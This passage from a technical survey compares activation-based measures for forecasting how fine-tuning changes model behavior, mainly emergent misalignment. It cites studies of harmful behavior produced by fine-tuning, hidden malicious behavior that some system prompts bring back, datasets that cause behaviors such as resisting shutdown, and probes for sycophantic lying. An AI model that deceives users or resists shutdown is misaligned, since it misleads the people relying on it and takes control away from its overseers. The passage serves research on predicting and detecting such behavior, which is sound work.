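The correlation of −0.73 is for bins of prompts. Averaging within bins removes much of the variation between prompts at similar distances, so the correlation for single prompts is weaker. Robinson found the same effect in 1950 in data from the 1930 US census, where race and illiteracy had a correlation of 0.946 across nine regions but only 0.203 across individuals (*A Unified Theory of Scale*, 2026). Breheny warns in *Correlation*, a set of biostatistics lecture notes, that replacing individual measurements with averages gives "a higher correlation than there really is."

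A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let $x$ be a prompt's closeness to the training centroid and $y$ its harm score, both scaled to have a variance of 1, and suppose that

$$y = \rho x + \text{noise}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation for single prompts and the noise is Gaussian with variance $1 - \rho^2$. Now sort the prompts by $x$ and average them in bins of $m$. Prompts in the same bin have nearly the same $x$, so averaging hardly changes $x$ but divides the variance of the noise by $m$. The correlation across bins is then

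$$r_{\text{bins}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + (1 - \rho^2)/m}}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$ and $m = 20$, this is $0.3 / \sqrt{0.09 + 0.0455}$, or 0.81.

| Correlation for single prompts | Bins of 5 | Bins of 20 | Bins of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

A Spearman correlation of −0.73 across bins of 20 prompts implies a correlation of about −0.24 for single prompts, so distance explains about 6% of the variance in harm at that level. Of two prompts picked at random, the closer one will have the higher harm score about 58% of the time. For two random bins, the figure is about 77%.

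These are rough estimates, because real harm scores do not follow a Gaussian distribution and −0.73 is an average over 12 pairs. Some of the noise also comes from the judge, GPT-5.4, whose scores correlated at about 0.6 with human scores and with scores from two other models. If two judges whose scores correlate at 0.6 are equally noisy, the correlation between distance and a noise-free harm score would be about −0.24/√0.6, or −0.31.

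If $\rho$ is 0, the expected correlation across bins is also 0. A correlation of 0.24 over 822 prompts is about seven standard errors from zero, so distance does contain information about harm, but it predicts harm only weakly for individual prompts. It may predict better for groups of prompts, though not necessarily as well as it does for the bins. Each bin contains prompts at nearly the same distance, while a natural group, such as all questions about cooking, contains prompts at many distances.

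The choice of layer also probably makes the reported correlation somewhat too strong. For each pair of model and dataset, Li and colleagues show the layer with the best correlation, and they picked it using the same prompts they used to measure the correlation. With about 42 bins and no real relationship, a correlation would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.16, and the most negative correlation among ten independent layers would average about −0.24. Selection alone therefore can't account for −0.73, and their results for other layers show negative correlations across much of each model. Choosing the layer on separate prompts would remove this bias.

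Zhang and colleagues' regression predicted scores for single prompts instead of bins, using the squared projections of each activation onto 150 random directions. It explained 20% to 50% of the variance, which is equivalent to correlations of 0.45 to 0.71. Part of its advantage over distance comes from less noisy scores, since the researchers averaged 50 or 100 answers to each prompt, and part comes from fitting the regression to scores from the fine-tuned model. Still, activations seem to contain much more information about harm than their distance from a centroid does.

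The harmlessness scores of the pretrained model, which has had no training as an assistant, are a simple alternative predictor. On the same study's two larger question sets, they had an average correlation of 0.30 with the scores after narrow fine-tuning. That is about as strong as the estimate for distance, although the prompts and models were different. It is therefore worth checking whether adding distance improves predictions based on existing models' scores.

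### When vector length dominates

Euclidean distance gave a correlation with the wrong sign when Li and colleagues used it for Gemma trained on insecure code. Prompts farther from the training centroid were more harmful. The reason becomes clear if we split the squared distance into a part due to length and a part due to direction:

$$\lVert h' - \mu_A \rVert^2 = \big(\lVert h' \rVert - \lVert \mu_A \rVert\big)^2 + 2\, \lVert h' \rVert\, \lVert \mu_A \rVert\, d_{\cos}$$

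At the layer used, the lengths of Gemma's activations varied widely around an average of about 62,000, but their cosine similarities were all between 0.95 and 0.99. Their directions differed so little that the first term dominated.

For example, one prompt's activation vector might have length 50,000 and a cosine distance of 0.05 from the centroid, while another's has length 80,000 and a cosine distance of 0.01. The second is closer in direction. If the centroid has length 40,000, their Euclidean distances from it are about 17,300 and 40,800, so the second is farther away by that measure. If the centroid has length 90,000, the distances are about 45,300 and 15,600, and the order reverses.

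Both patterns seem to occur in Gemma. With insecure code as the training data, the correlation between length and Euclidean distance across bins was 0.99, as we would expect if the centroid is shorter than most evaluation activations. Longer activations also went with more harm (correlation 0.75), so harm appeared to rise with distance. With bad medical advice, the correlation between length and distance was −0.89. Longer activations again went with more harm, so harm fell with distance, as the theory predicts. But this agreement may also come largely from length, so it is weak evidence that nearby prompts change more. Li and colleagues leave open why length is related to harm.

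Length also makes Euclidean distances hard to compare between layers. In a 46-layer Gemma model, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that the average length grew from about 940 at the first layer to 42,900 at the last. Summing distances over layers would give the late layers most of the weight. Scaling $h'$ and $\mu_A$ to length 1 avoids both problems, but the squared Euclidean distance is then twice the cosine distance, so the two give the same ranking.

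### Small changes to a prompt

Centroid distance predicts much less well when prompts have nearly the same meaning. Li and colleagues appended one or a few random tokens, in 200 different ways, to the eight questions from the original work on emergent misalignment. They sampled 30 answers to each version and averaged the scores. The added tokens hardly changed the meaning, but the scores for versions of the same question differed by 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. They also tested 100 paraphrases of the questions.

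They then compared three ways of predicting which versions would be more harmful. One was distance from the training centroid. Another was projection onto the misalignment direction, which is the dot product of the activation with that direction. The third was projection onto a new direction $v$, which they fitted by ridge regression to the 822 chat prompts. If $x_i$ is the untrained model's activation for prompt $i$, averaged over the tokens of a response, and $y_i$ is the fine-tuned model's harm score, then $v$ minimizes

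$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big((x_i - \mu_A) \cdot v - y_i\big)^2 + \alpha \lVert v \rVert^2$$

where cross-validation sets the penalty $\alpha$. The table shows Spearman correlations, which they calculated separately for each question over 20 bins and then averaged.

| Model and training data | Change to prompt | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medical | Added tokens | −0.06 | +0.34 | +0.53 |
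| Qwen2.5 32B, medical | Paraphrase | −0.23 | +0.24 | +0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | +0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | −0.03 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Added tokens | −0.12 | +0.69 | +0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, insecure code | Paraphrase | +0.07 | +0.15 | +0.33 |

Most of these correlations are close to zero, whereas a useful distance would have strongly negative ones. The fitted direction did better in all six cases, although binning inflates its correlations too.

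A direction can predict better than distance because distance ignores which way an activation lies from the centroid. In the two-cluster example, prompts at (5, 0) and (3, 0) are both 1 away from A's centroid, but if $v$ is (1, 0), the first scores +1 and the second −1. The random tokens may move an activation toward more or less harm without much changing its distance from the centroid.

Like the regression by Zhang and colleagues, however, the fitted direction needs harm scores from the fine-tuned model, so it cannot forecast the effect of a new dataset. It also poorly describes how harm falls off with distance. Its regression has no intercept, so it predicts a harm score of 0 for a prompt exactly at the training centroid, where the distance account predicts the most harm.

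### Which system prompts bring a behavior back

Kwon and colleagues used similarity to a centroid for a different purpose. Their malicious-assistant models were trained with inoculation prompting. This method adds an instruction to the training examples that explicitly asks for the bad behavior, so that the model rarely shows it without the instruction. But other system prompts, including some that look harmless, can also bring the behavior back. In earlier work, "You write secure code" brought back misalignment in a model trained with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant."

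To find out which system prompts have this effect, they fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five harmful datasets, using the evil-assistant instruction. They wrote 18 system prompts, ranging from "You give bad advice" to "You are an advisor," and measured how often each one produced misaligned answers. They also trained models to answer math problems in a foreign language and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always capitalize your responses," and tested 20 system prompts on these models.

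Their predictor is the cosine similarity between the activation at the last prompt token and the average activation over the training examples, including the instruction. For each system prompt, they averaged this similarity over questions they did not use to measure behavior. For comparison, they also measured how similar each system prompt was to the training instruction using a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into a vector that represents its meaning. The table shows the average Spearman correlations with the rate of the behavior.

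| Behavior | Model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The difference is largest for capital letters. The system prompts in that case included "Do not write in uppercase," which has the same subject as the training instruction but the opposite meaning, and prompts such as "Write like a royal herald," which suggest capitals without mentioning them. Text similarity is likely to be misleading for both kinds of prompt.

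The evidence that activations predict better than text similarity is weaker for misalignment. With only 18 system prompts, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.91, which includes the 0.51 for text similarity. Averaging over five datasets doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because all five share the same system prompts.

The correlations are also not directly comparable with those for single chat prompts. Each point in the misalignment results averages 50 answers to each of eight questions, which greatly reduces noise. More importantly, Kwon and colleagues took the activations from the fine-tuned model. Their method can help a developer find prompts that trigger a hidden behavior in an existing model, but it does not forecast that behavior before training. Training itself may have moved the activations of effective system prompts toward those of the training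 examples. Repeating the comparison with activations from the model before fine-tuning would show how much of the correlation remains.

### Using the training responses

Distances based on prompt activations are identical for two datasets that pair the same questions with different answers. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, developed another score based on averages, the projection difference, that does use the answers. They first compute a direction for a trait such as evil. They average a model's activations when a system prompt encourages the trait, do the same when a system prompt discourages it, and subtract the second average from the first. The projection difference then compares the training responses with the untrained model's own responses to the same prompts:

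$$\Delta P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big(a(x_i, y_i) - a(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big) \cdot v$$

Here $a(x, y)$ is the average activation over the tokens of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_i$ is the training response, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's own response, and $v$ is the trait direction scaled to length 1. A large positive projection difference means the training responses show more of the trait than the model's own responses do. In the experiments, models trained on datasets with larger projection differences tended to show more of the trait.

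Because the dot product is linear, $\Delta P$ depends only on the centroids of the two sets of responses. Suppose the trait direction is (0, 1) and the model's own responses have the centroid (3, 2). Training responses with the centroid (3, 6) have a projection difference of 4. A training centroid of (7, 2) is just as far from the model's own centroid, but the projection difference is 0 because the two centroids differ only in a direction perpendicular to the trait direction.

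The projection difference gives one number for each training set and trait, so it can help a developer choose between training sets. It doesn't show on which evaluation prompts the model's responses will change, and it covers only traits for which someone has computed a direction. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) applies a similar projection to the model's average activation at successive checkpoints, which can reveal a problem early in a training run but not before the run starts.

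Larger tests of these scores are now possible. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues released 6,575 datasets with *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). The datasets look ordinary, but each causes one of eight unexpected behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. The researchers suggest using them to test methods that predict side effects, including screening with persona vectors. In 63% of trials on 64 of the datasets, machine learning researchers correctly predicted a behavior that the data caused, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model that read the same data was correct in 86%.

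Reading the training data is therefore a serious alternative to measuring activations. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had a language model rate how strongly and how broadly each dataset encouraged misbehavior. To forecast each type of failure, they combined these ratings with its past frequency and the target model's tendency toward it before training. When they compared a randomly chosen case in which a failure increased with one in which it did not, the forecast was higher for the first about 80% of the time. Language models that forecast without this procedure scored 48% to 65%. The approach also works for proprietary models whose activations outsiders cannot obtain, such as GPT-4.1, one of the five target models tested.

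## Adding spread and direction: covariance and subspace measures

The covariance matrix describes how a prompt set's activations scatter around their centroid, which the centroid alone doesn't show. A forecaster can compare two covariance matrices directly, use one to rescale the gap between centroids, or use one to find the directions in which the training prompts' activations vary most. These measures still don't capture the whole distribution, because two sets can have identical centroids and covariances even when one forms a single cloud and the other forms two separate clumps.

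### Comparing two covariance matrices

The correlation alignment (CORAL) distance between A and B is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of their covariance matrices:

$$d_{\text{CORAL}}(A, B) = \lVert C_A - C_B \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{j,k} \big( (C_A)_{jk} - (C_B)_{jk} \big)^2$$

Some versions divide this by $4d^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, which makes no difference to rankings within one layer.

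In the two-cluster example, A has activations (4, 3) and (4, −3), so all its spread is in the second coordinate, with a variance of 9. C has the same spread, and B, a single point, has none:

$$C_A = C_C = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The CORAL distance from A is therefore 81 for B and 0 for C, the reverse of the ranking by centroid distance. The CORAL ranking matches the results for the Gaussian learner of width 2, where C's outputs changed more than B's, but only because C lies close to A. If C moved a thousand units to the left, its CORAL distance would still be 0, but the Gaussian learner would leave C's outputs unchanged.

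CORAL is therefore more useful as an addition to centroid distance than as a replacement, but adding the two requires choosing weights. Doubling every activation multiplies the squared centroid distance by 4 and the CORAL distance by 16. Activation norms usually grow from layer to layer, so any fixed weighting would balance the two distances differently at each layer.

A covariance matrix also takes far more data to estimate than a centroid. With 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Suppose we draw two samples of $n$ prompts from the same Gaussian distribution with covariance $C$. Their true CORAL distance is 0, but the expected distance between the samples, as a multiple of $\lVert C \rVert_F^2$, is about

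$$\frac{2(r + 1)}{n} \qquad \text{where} \qquad r = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}$$

Here $r$ is the effective number of dimensions. If the activations spread equally in all 4,096 directions, two samples of 1,000 prompts give a multiple of 8.2, and sampling noise is larger than most real differences. If $r$ is 100, the multiple is only 0.2. Real activations seem closer to the second case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports an effective dimensionality below 100 for its data, in a model whose activations have 8,192 dimensions. Even so, a CORAL distance means little until the forecaster compares it with the noise floor, which is the distance between two random halves of one prompt set.

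### Measuring gaps in units of spread

A gap of one unit between two centroids is large if the activations hardly vary in that direction and small if they vary a lot. The Fisher distance takes this into account. If $\delta$ is the difference between the centroids and $C$ is the average of the two covariance matrices, it is

$$d_{\text{Fisher}} = \sqrt{\delta^\top C^{-1} \delta}$$

This is the largest gap between the two centroids along any single direction, measured in standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance uses the same formula for a single prompt, with $\delta = h' - \mu_A$ and the covariance of A alone.

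In the two-cluster example, the centroids of A and B coincide, so their Fisher distance is 0. A and C differ by one unit in the first coordinate, where neither set has any spread, so the covariance matrix $C$ has no inverse and the distance is infinite. Adding 0.01 to each diagonal entry of the matrix reduces the distance to 10. A one-unit gap in the second coordinate, where the standard deviation is 3, would give a distance of only 0.33.

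The same problem arises with real activations. If there are more dimensions than prompts, some direction will usually separate the two samples perfectly with no spread within either. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports Fisher distances from 22 to more than 2,700 between classes of text, such as true and false statements. Each calculation used at most about 2,000 examples, and the activations had thousands of dimensions, so the small samples probably inflated these values. A forecaster who uses the Fisher distance has to stabilize the covariance matrix, either by adding a constant to its diagonal or by shrinking it toward a simpler matrix, and the distance depends on the size of the constant or the amount of shrinkage.

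The same rescaling can correct the cosine between a prompt and the training centroid:

$$\cos_{S^{-1}}(h', \mu_A) = \frac{h'^\top S^{-1} \mu_A}{\sqrt{h'^\top S^{-1} h'}\; \sqrt{\mu_A^\top S^{-1} \mu_A}}$$

where $S$ is the stabilized covariance of A. The numerator is the one in the ridge formula for training to the end. In the earlier example with four training prompts and a centroid at (3, 3), new prompts at (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have an ordinary cosine of 0.71 with the centroid. With almost no stabilizing constant, the corrected cosines are 0 and 0.71. That agrees with the linear learner, which changed only the output for (0, 3).

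### Subspace overlap

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a set of activations varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that varies most, and so on. Subspace overlap is the share of an evaluation activation's length that lies in the top $k$ of these directions, after subtracting the training centroid:

$$\text{overlap}(h') = \frac{\lVert V_k^\top (h' - \mu_A) \rVert}{\lVert h' - \mu_A \rVert}$$

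The columns of $V_k$ are the top $k$ principal components of A. The overlap ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with $k$. When $k$ is 128, a random direction in 5,120 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.16, so the baseline is 0.16 rather than 0.

In the two-cluster example, A varies only in the second coordinate, so with $k = 1$ the component is (0, 1). Subtracting A's centroid from C's first activation, (3, 3), leaves (−1, 3), which has an overlap of $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95, as does C's other activation. B lies at A's centroid, so its overlap is 0/0. If B moved slightly to the right, its overlap would be 0, and if it moved slightly up, it would be 1. A prompt at (4, 300), far from everything in A, also has an overlap of 1. Overlap therefore ignores distance and is unreliable for prompts close to the centroid.

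| Measure | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between centroids | 0 | 1 |
| CORAL distance | 81 | 0 |
| Fisher distance, 0.01 added to the diagonal | 0 | 10 |
| Subspace overlap, $k = 1$ | Undefined | 0.95 |

### Predicting whether a linear probe transfers

The strongest results for a covariance-weighted similarity come from linear probes rather than fine-tuned models. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a weighted sum of a model's activations, without changing the model. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. The datasets covered five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical), several existing tests of deception, and two new kinds of lie. In one, sycophantic lying, the model abandons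 its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against what the user expects.

They scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one, where 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lie. The ordinary cosine between two probes' weight vectors predicted this pattern poorly because it was near zero for most pairs. These included the definitional and empirical probes, although the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements, and the sycophancy and definitional probes, where the sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional statements.

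The Mahalanobis cosine was a much better guide. For weight vectors $u$ and $v$, it is

$$\cos_C(u, v) = \frac{u^\top C v}{\sqrt{u^\top C u}\; \sqrt{v^\top C v}}$$

where $C$ is the covariance of the test data. The formula for activations has $S^{-1}$ in this place, because a weight matters more in directions where the data vary more. The Mahalanobis cosine is also the Pearson correlation between the two probes' outputs on the test data. For example, the weight vectors (5, 1) and (−5, 1) have an ordinary cosine of −0.92. On A in the two-cluster example, one gives outputs of 23 and 17 and the other −17 and −23. The outputs differ by a constant 40, so both probes rank the prompts identically, and their Mahalanobis cosine is 1.

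Across pairs of real datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues also simulated five data distributions with 500 to 1,000 dimensions, some skewed or with many extreme values, and found an R² of 0.96 to 1.00 for the Mahalanobis cosine and 0.01 to 0.55 for the ordinary cosine. The follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the comparison to two more models, other layers, and tasks such as gender and topic classification. The Mahalanobis cosine had an R² above 0.93 in all eight conditions, while the ordinary cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

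The follow-up also explains why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let $s$ be the gap between a probe's average outputs for the two classes, divided by the spread of its outputs within a class. If the classes are equally common, the outputs within each are Gaussian, and the Fisher distance between them is large, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \qquad\qquad \cos_C = \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}$$

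where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Both level off as $s$ grows, and at similar rates:

| $s$ | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Between successive rows, AUROC rises by 0.58, 0.62 and 0.49 per unit of cosine.

The result depends on using the full covariance matrix. When Ying and colleagues kept only the variance of each coordinate, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.44 on the truthfulness data and from 0.94 to 0.002 on standard language tasks. R² also fell to 0.79 when the probes were differences between class averages.

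However, the Mahalanobis cosine is hardly a forecast here, because it compares the candidate probe with a reference probe trained on labeled data from the target, and anyone who has those labels can test the candidate directly. The reference probe classifies its own data almost perfectly, so its outputs are close to the correct labels, and the cosine is close to the correlation between the candidate's outputs and those labels. For a fine-tuned model, the equivalent would be to train on B to predict how training on A affects B. The follow-up proposes finding the target direction with an unsupervised method, which would remove the need for labels.

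### Overlap and the direction of activation shifts

Zhang and colleagues tested subspace overlap on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models that they fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code. They evaluated the models on 320 harmful requests or 1,414 ordinary user questions. Before training, they measured each evaluation prompt's overlap with the training prompts. After training, they measured how far each evaluation prompt's activation had shifted and tried to rebuild that shift from the training prompts' average shift and the top principal components of their shifts. The outcome measure was the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and real shifts, which was typically 0.7 to 0.9 with 128 components and activations from the last prompt token.

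Shifts were easier to rebuild for prompts that had more overlap before training. The table shows the share of variation in the outcome explained by a curve fitted to the overlap, averaged over three combinations of model, training data and evaluation set.

| Layer | $k$ | Last prompt token | Average over tokens | Random directions, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 16 | 73% | 15% | 5% |
| 32 | 128 | 84% | 25% | 3% |
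| 64 | 16 | 30% | 14% | 3% |
| 64 | 128 | 26% | 18% | 4% |

The control with random directions shows that the relationship depends on the training set's own components and would not appear with an arbitrary set of 128 directions. However, the result depends heavily on the layer and token position. At layer 64, the last layer, from which the model computes its answer, the overlap explained less than a third of the variation.

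Part of the relationship may also follow from algebra alone. If training changes one weight matrix by $\Delta W$, the matrix's output for an activation $h$ shifts by $\Delta W h$. Suppose an evaluation activation equals the training centroid plus some combination of the training components. Its shift is then the average training shift plus the same combination of the components' shifts, so those shifts are enough to rebuild it exactly. This is true for any $\Delta W$, including a random one. Repeating the analysis with random weight changes of the same size would show how much of the 84% reflects what the model learned.

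The outcome measured is the direction of the activation shift, not a change in behavior. Activations on two prompts can shift in the same direction by very different amounts, and the cosine doesn't reflect the difference. A shift along the training prompts' directions could also leave the answer harmless. Like other measures based on prompts alone, overlap can't distinguish good financial advice from bad.

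In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues did predict behavior from random projections of the evaluation prompts' activations. They used Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. For the ordinary user questions, predicting the average harmlessness score for every prompt gave a typical error of 26.5 points, and the regression reduced this to about 20. Activations from the pretrained model worked nearly as well as those from the fine-tuned model. Averaging over tokens made the predictions slightly better for the models trained on financial advice and clearly worse for the one trained on insecure code.

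These predictions use only the evaluation prompts, without comparing them to the training set, so the regression could have learned which prompts are easy to answer harmfully regardless of the training data. But the team calculated overlaps and harmlessness scores for the same three combinations. Correlating the two would directly test whether overlap predicts behavior and would require no further training.

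### How much an average captures

Covariance is worth estimating only if centroids miss something that affects behavior. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, measured how much of a change in activations comes from a shift in the centroid. They gave six models the same texts or images with two different instructions, for example to name a story's topic or the emotion it expresses. They then looked for a single map that turns the activations under one instruction into those under the other, and tested increasingly flexible maps on held-out texts and images:

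- A translation adds the same vector to every activation.
- A rigid map with uniform scaling can also rotate or reflect the activations and stretch them equally in all directions.
- A map with axis scaling can stretch each rotated axis by a different amount.
- An affine map allows any linear mixing of dimensions.
- A small neural network allows nonlinear changes.

Translation explained the largest share of the change, especially in early layers. Moving to an affine map added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the neural network added the least. The difference between centroids fully captures a translation, which CORAL does not detect.

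To see which parts affect behavior, Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the activation at one layer with its mapped version and let the model continue. Translation alone steered the answers substantially toward the new instruction, and each more flexible map brought them closer. A translation can't regroup stories by emotion instead of topic, because it keeps the distances between them unchanged. The affine map was the least flexible map that came close to the grouping under the new instruction. So the part of the change that an average misses was small but had a disproportionate effect on behavior.

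These experiments changed the instruction but not the weights, so fine-tuning may work differently. Zhang and colleagues ran a rough equivalent for fine-tuning by adding the training prompts' average activation shift to each evaluation prompt's original activation. At layer 32 this brought the activations closer to their real values after fine-tuning, but at layer 64 it sometimes did not.

Averages also do well at separating true answers from false ones. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of factual and hallucinated answers. They compared classifiers that use different amounts of information about the activations:

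| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference between the two centroids | 0.834 |
| The same difference, rescaled by a shrunken covariance | 0.920 |
| Regularized logistic regression on all dimensions | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the centroid difference | 0.499 |

The result in the last row follows from the mathematics, so it does not show that the whole signal lies in the centroids. When two classes have the same average, the best logistic regression on the training data gives every dimension a weight of zero, however much the classes differ in spread or shape. The comparison with a small neural network is more informative because the network could have used such differences. Its AUROC was still within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

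Adding covariance to the centroid difference closed about 73% of the gap between the simple projection and the best classifier. The shrinkage was essential. When Lee and colleagues rescaled every direction to equal variance before the logistic regression, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790 because this amplified noise in directions with little real variation. A Mahalanobis or Fisher distance without enough stabilization could fail the same way.

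The centroid difference accounted for less than 3% of the total variance. This could be a problem for subspace overlap, because the top components may not include the direction of that difference. Here a large $k$ was enough, since a classifier restricted to the top 100 directions still reached 0.929.

An average that works well on one dataset may not work on another. The centroid differences from two halves of the same dataset had a cosine similarity of about 0.85, but those from different datasets had a cosine similarity of 0.12. Probes also transferred better between pairs of datasets whose centroid differences had higher cosine similarity (correlation 0.86), though the three datasets gave only six transfers to compare. In a small trial, the direction from prewritten answers did no better than chance on answers the model generated itself.

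Work on steering vectors gives the clearest case of spread predicting behavior. A steering vector is the average difference between activations with and without some behavior, and researchers add it to a model's activations to produce more of that behavior. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested a vector for each of 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B, made from pairs of answers that did and did not show the behavior. The vectors worked on average, but they had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test questions. That share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behavior to 50% for the least.

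How closely the individual activation differences agreed in direction predicted which steering vectors would work. Suppose one behavior has activation differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), and another has (3, 9) and (3, −9). Both average to (3, 0), so their steering vectors are identical. But each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with that average for the first behavior, and only 0.32 for the second. In the experiments, behaviors with higher cosines had larger steering effects and fewer questions that steering moved the wrong way. The same was true of behaviors whose two sets of activations were farther apart relative to their spread along the line between their centroids.

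More data would not fix the unreliable vectors. Braun's longer account of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), compared vectors from small samples with one from 500 pairs. For most behaviors, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector, and the experiments used 250 pairs. The averages were already well estimated, but for some behaviors they described few of the individual examples. *From Data to Behavior* also makes its forecasts by adding an average activation to a model, so the scatter of the training activations might help show which forecasts to trust.

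## Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much more similar prompts are, on average, to others in their own set than to those in another set. On average, this gap is zero if both sets come from the same source and positive if the sources differ. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) uses MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution.

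The similarity comes from a kernel, a function $k(a, b)$ that takes two activations and returns one number. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, whose width $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is

$$\text{MMD}^2(A, B) = \operatorname{avg} k(a, a') + \operatorname{avg} k(b, b') - 2 \operatorname{avg} k(a, b)$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are independent draws from A, and $b$ and $b'$ from B. There are two common ways to estimate it from $m$ prompts in A and $n$ in B. The biased estimator averages over all pairs, including each activation paired with itself:

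$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i, a_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(b_i, b_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(a_i, b_j)$$

The unbiased estimator leaves out the self-pairs and divides the first two sums by $m(m-1)$ and $n(n-1)$ instead. With a Gaussian kernel, every self-pair has a similarity of 1, so including them inflates the average similarity within each set. The biased estimate is therefore above zero even when the distributions are identical. The unbiased estimate is right on average but can be negative.

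The name comes from an equivalent definition. The MMD is the largest amount by which a function's mean on A can exceed its mean on B, among all functions of an activation up to a certain smoothness. The kernel determines how smooth the functions must be.

### What each kernel detects

With the linear kernel $k(a, b) = a \cdot b$, the average over all pairs is the dot product of the two centroids, and the formula becomes

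$$\mu_A \cdot \mu_A + \mu_B \cdot \mu_B - 2\,\mu_A \cdot \mu_B = \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2$$

How much MMD adds to a comparison of centroids depends only on the kernel. With a linear kernel, MMD is the Euclidean distance between the centroids. With the kernel $(a \cdot b)^2$, applied after subtracting each set's own centroid, the squared MMD is the CORAL distance between covariance matrices. Gretton and colleagues show that with a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so any difference between them makes it positive.

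In the two-cluster example, A has activations (4, 3) and (4, −3), B has (4, 0), and C has (3, 3) and (3, −3). These are whole distributions rather than samples, so the self-pairs belong in the averages. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2, the average similarity is 0.506 within A and within C, and 1 within B. It is 0.325 between A and B, and 0.446 between A and C. This gives

$$\text{MMD}^2(A, B) = 0.506 + 1 - 2(0.325) = 0.86$$

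$$\text{MMD}^2(A, C) = 0.506 + 0.506 - 2(0.446) = 0.12$$

C is now much closer to A than B is, the reverse of the order by centroid distance. Widening the kernel eventually restores the centroid order:

| Kernel | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian, width 2 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Gaussian, width 3 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| Gaussian, width 8 | 0.0132 | 0.0137 |
| Gaussian, width 100 | 0.0000006 | 0.0001 |

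When the width is much larger than the distances between activations, the kernel is close to $1 - \lVert a - b \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, and the squared MMD is close to $\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 / \sigma^2$. At width 100, the squared MMD is the squared centroid distance divided by 10,000, plus a tiny remainder.

### A narrow evaluation set looks distant

At width 3, C is closer to A than B is by MMD, although the learner with the same kernel changed B more. The mismatch comes from MMD's term for similarity within the evaluation set, which raises the MMD but doesn't affect how much the learner changes those prompts. If every training prompt has equal influence, a kernel learner changes a new prompt in proportion to its average similarity to A, which at this width is 0.61 for B and 0.54 for C.

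This can badly distort a forecast. Suppose A covers ten topics equally, and two prompts have an average similarity of 0.8 if they share a topic and 0 if they don't.

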